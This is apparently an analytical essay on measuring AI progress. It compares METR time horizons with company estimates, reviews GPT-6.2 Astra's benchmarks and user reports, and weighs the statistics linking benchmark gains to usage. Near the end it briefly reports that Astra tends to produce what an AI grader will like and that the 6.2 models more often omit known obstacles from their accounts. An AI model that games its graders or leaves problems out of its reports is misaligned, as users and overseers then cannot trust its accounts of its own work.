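The comparison has several weaknesses, however, the most important being that METR and the companies may measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume researchers who already know the code, a tenfold difference in speed would shrink the gap to only three to four times.

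The benchmark figures are also predictions. Naam extends the relationship between the index and the horizons of older models to newer ones. If the slope is the same as for Claude Mythos Preview, a nine-hour horizon at 80% success corresponds to about 35 hours at 50%, far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's earlier test became unreliable.

METR and OpenAI also define success differently. Most of METR's tasks have automatic checks, whereas OpenAI estimates whether an agent finished the job on its own. An agent that needs one small correction could pass under a more forgiving definition and fail under OpenAI's. However, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The agents and tools also differ, but METR's comparisons of Claude Code and Codex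 with its own harnesses suggest that this explains little of a 33-fold gap.

Naam's argument depends heavily on the 80% level. OpenAI's 50% horizon is roughly estimated at 2 hours 13 minutes, so the gap with the predicted 35 hours is about 16-fold, half the gap at 80%. The 50% horizon has also grown at close to METR's trend, a doubling about every 131 days for models released since 2023. Naam's criticism is strong for someone who needs reliable work without supervision, because the 80% figure matters more to them. The claim that real-world progress is much slower in general is weaker.

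Naam credits METR with understanding the difference between its tasks and messy work, and METR's November update added open-ended tasks that models handled less well. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the remaining gap, according to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review report. Naam's data come almost entirely from two companies because Anthropic has not published comparable figures.

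More internal data could settle some of this. If OpenAI ran an old and a new model on the same sample of past research tasks, changes in the mix of work would no longer affect the comparison. If METR's contractors timed some of those tasks, the two scales of human time would become comparable.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and its users

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, up from 99.9% and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that it matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and took the lead on GDPx, a professional benchmark, and that its gains were concentrated in science-heavy fields.

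Many users were unimpressed. Every, a company that tests models before launch on its 30-person team's coding, writing and design work, reported that "No one on our team loved Astra 6.2." Every found the model worse at writing and too quick to stop when building complete applications. None of those who tried it switched back to it.

Every had reviewed the previous release, GPT-6 Astra, more favorably, even though its benchmark scores were lower. The September review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We're still keeping Fable*, praised Astra's writing, consulting work and designs, but preferred Fable 5.1 for complicated applications and complained that Astra added unrequested text and interface elements.

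Other users were enthusiastic, especially those with hard, well-defined problems. One finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Opus 5.5, and several reported good results when another model supervised Astra. Mowshowitz thinks Astra is highly intelligent but poor at working out what the user wants. That fits the pattern of praise, and also the admission by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company has more work to do to make its models nice to work with. Mowshowitz also thinks Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like.

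User reports are weak evidence. People with strong opinions are more likely to post them, and few people compare two models on the same tasks without knowing which is which. Members of one team also influence each other, so reports from 30 colleagues are not independent. Users may also keep prompts and tools that suited the old model but don't suit the new one.

Small samples make this worse. Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1 on GDPval-AA implies that it wins 59% of direct comparisons. Even if that is its true win rate, someone who tries both models on five jobs will see Fable 5.2 lose most of them about a third of the time. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* admits to "confirmation bias" in praising Fable after it failed a question that a Gemini model got right. OpenAI's Sol answered the same question correctly on only some attempts.

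The most useful reports describe a specific fault that a tester can look for. For example, Every complained that Astra stops too soon, which a tester can check by counting unfinished applications across repeated runs. Another example is the finding that the 6.2 models more often omit known obstacles. A benchmark that checks only the final file would not detect these omissions, but a user who relied on the model's account would lose time because of them.

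OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) tested with usage records whether benchmark gains predict how people use models. It grouped GDPval tasks into 19 business departments and compared each department's gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 with the growth in its share of requests sent to the most capable models. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains accounted for about 12% of the variation in growth.

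With only 19 departments, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 95% level, and the plausible range for this one is −0.14 to 0.69. Price, usage limits and habit also affect how often people choose a model, so more requests don't necessarily mean better work. Noise in the benchmark could also hide a stronger relationship. If the analysis used the 220 public GDPval tasks, each department's gain is based on about 12 tasks.
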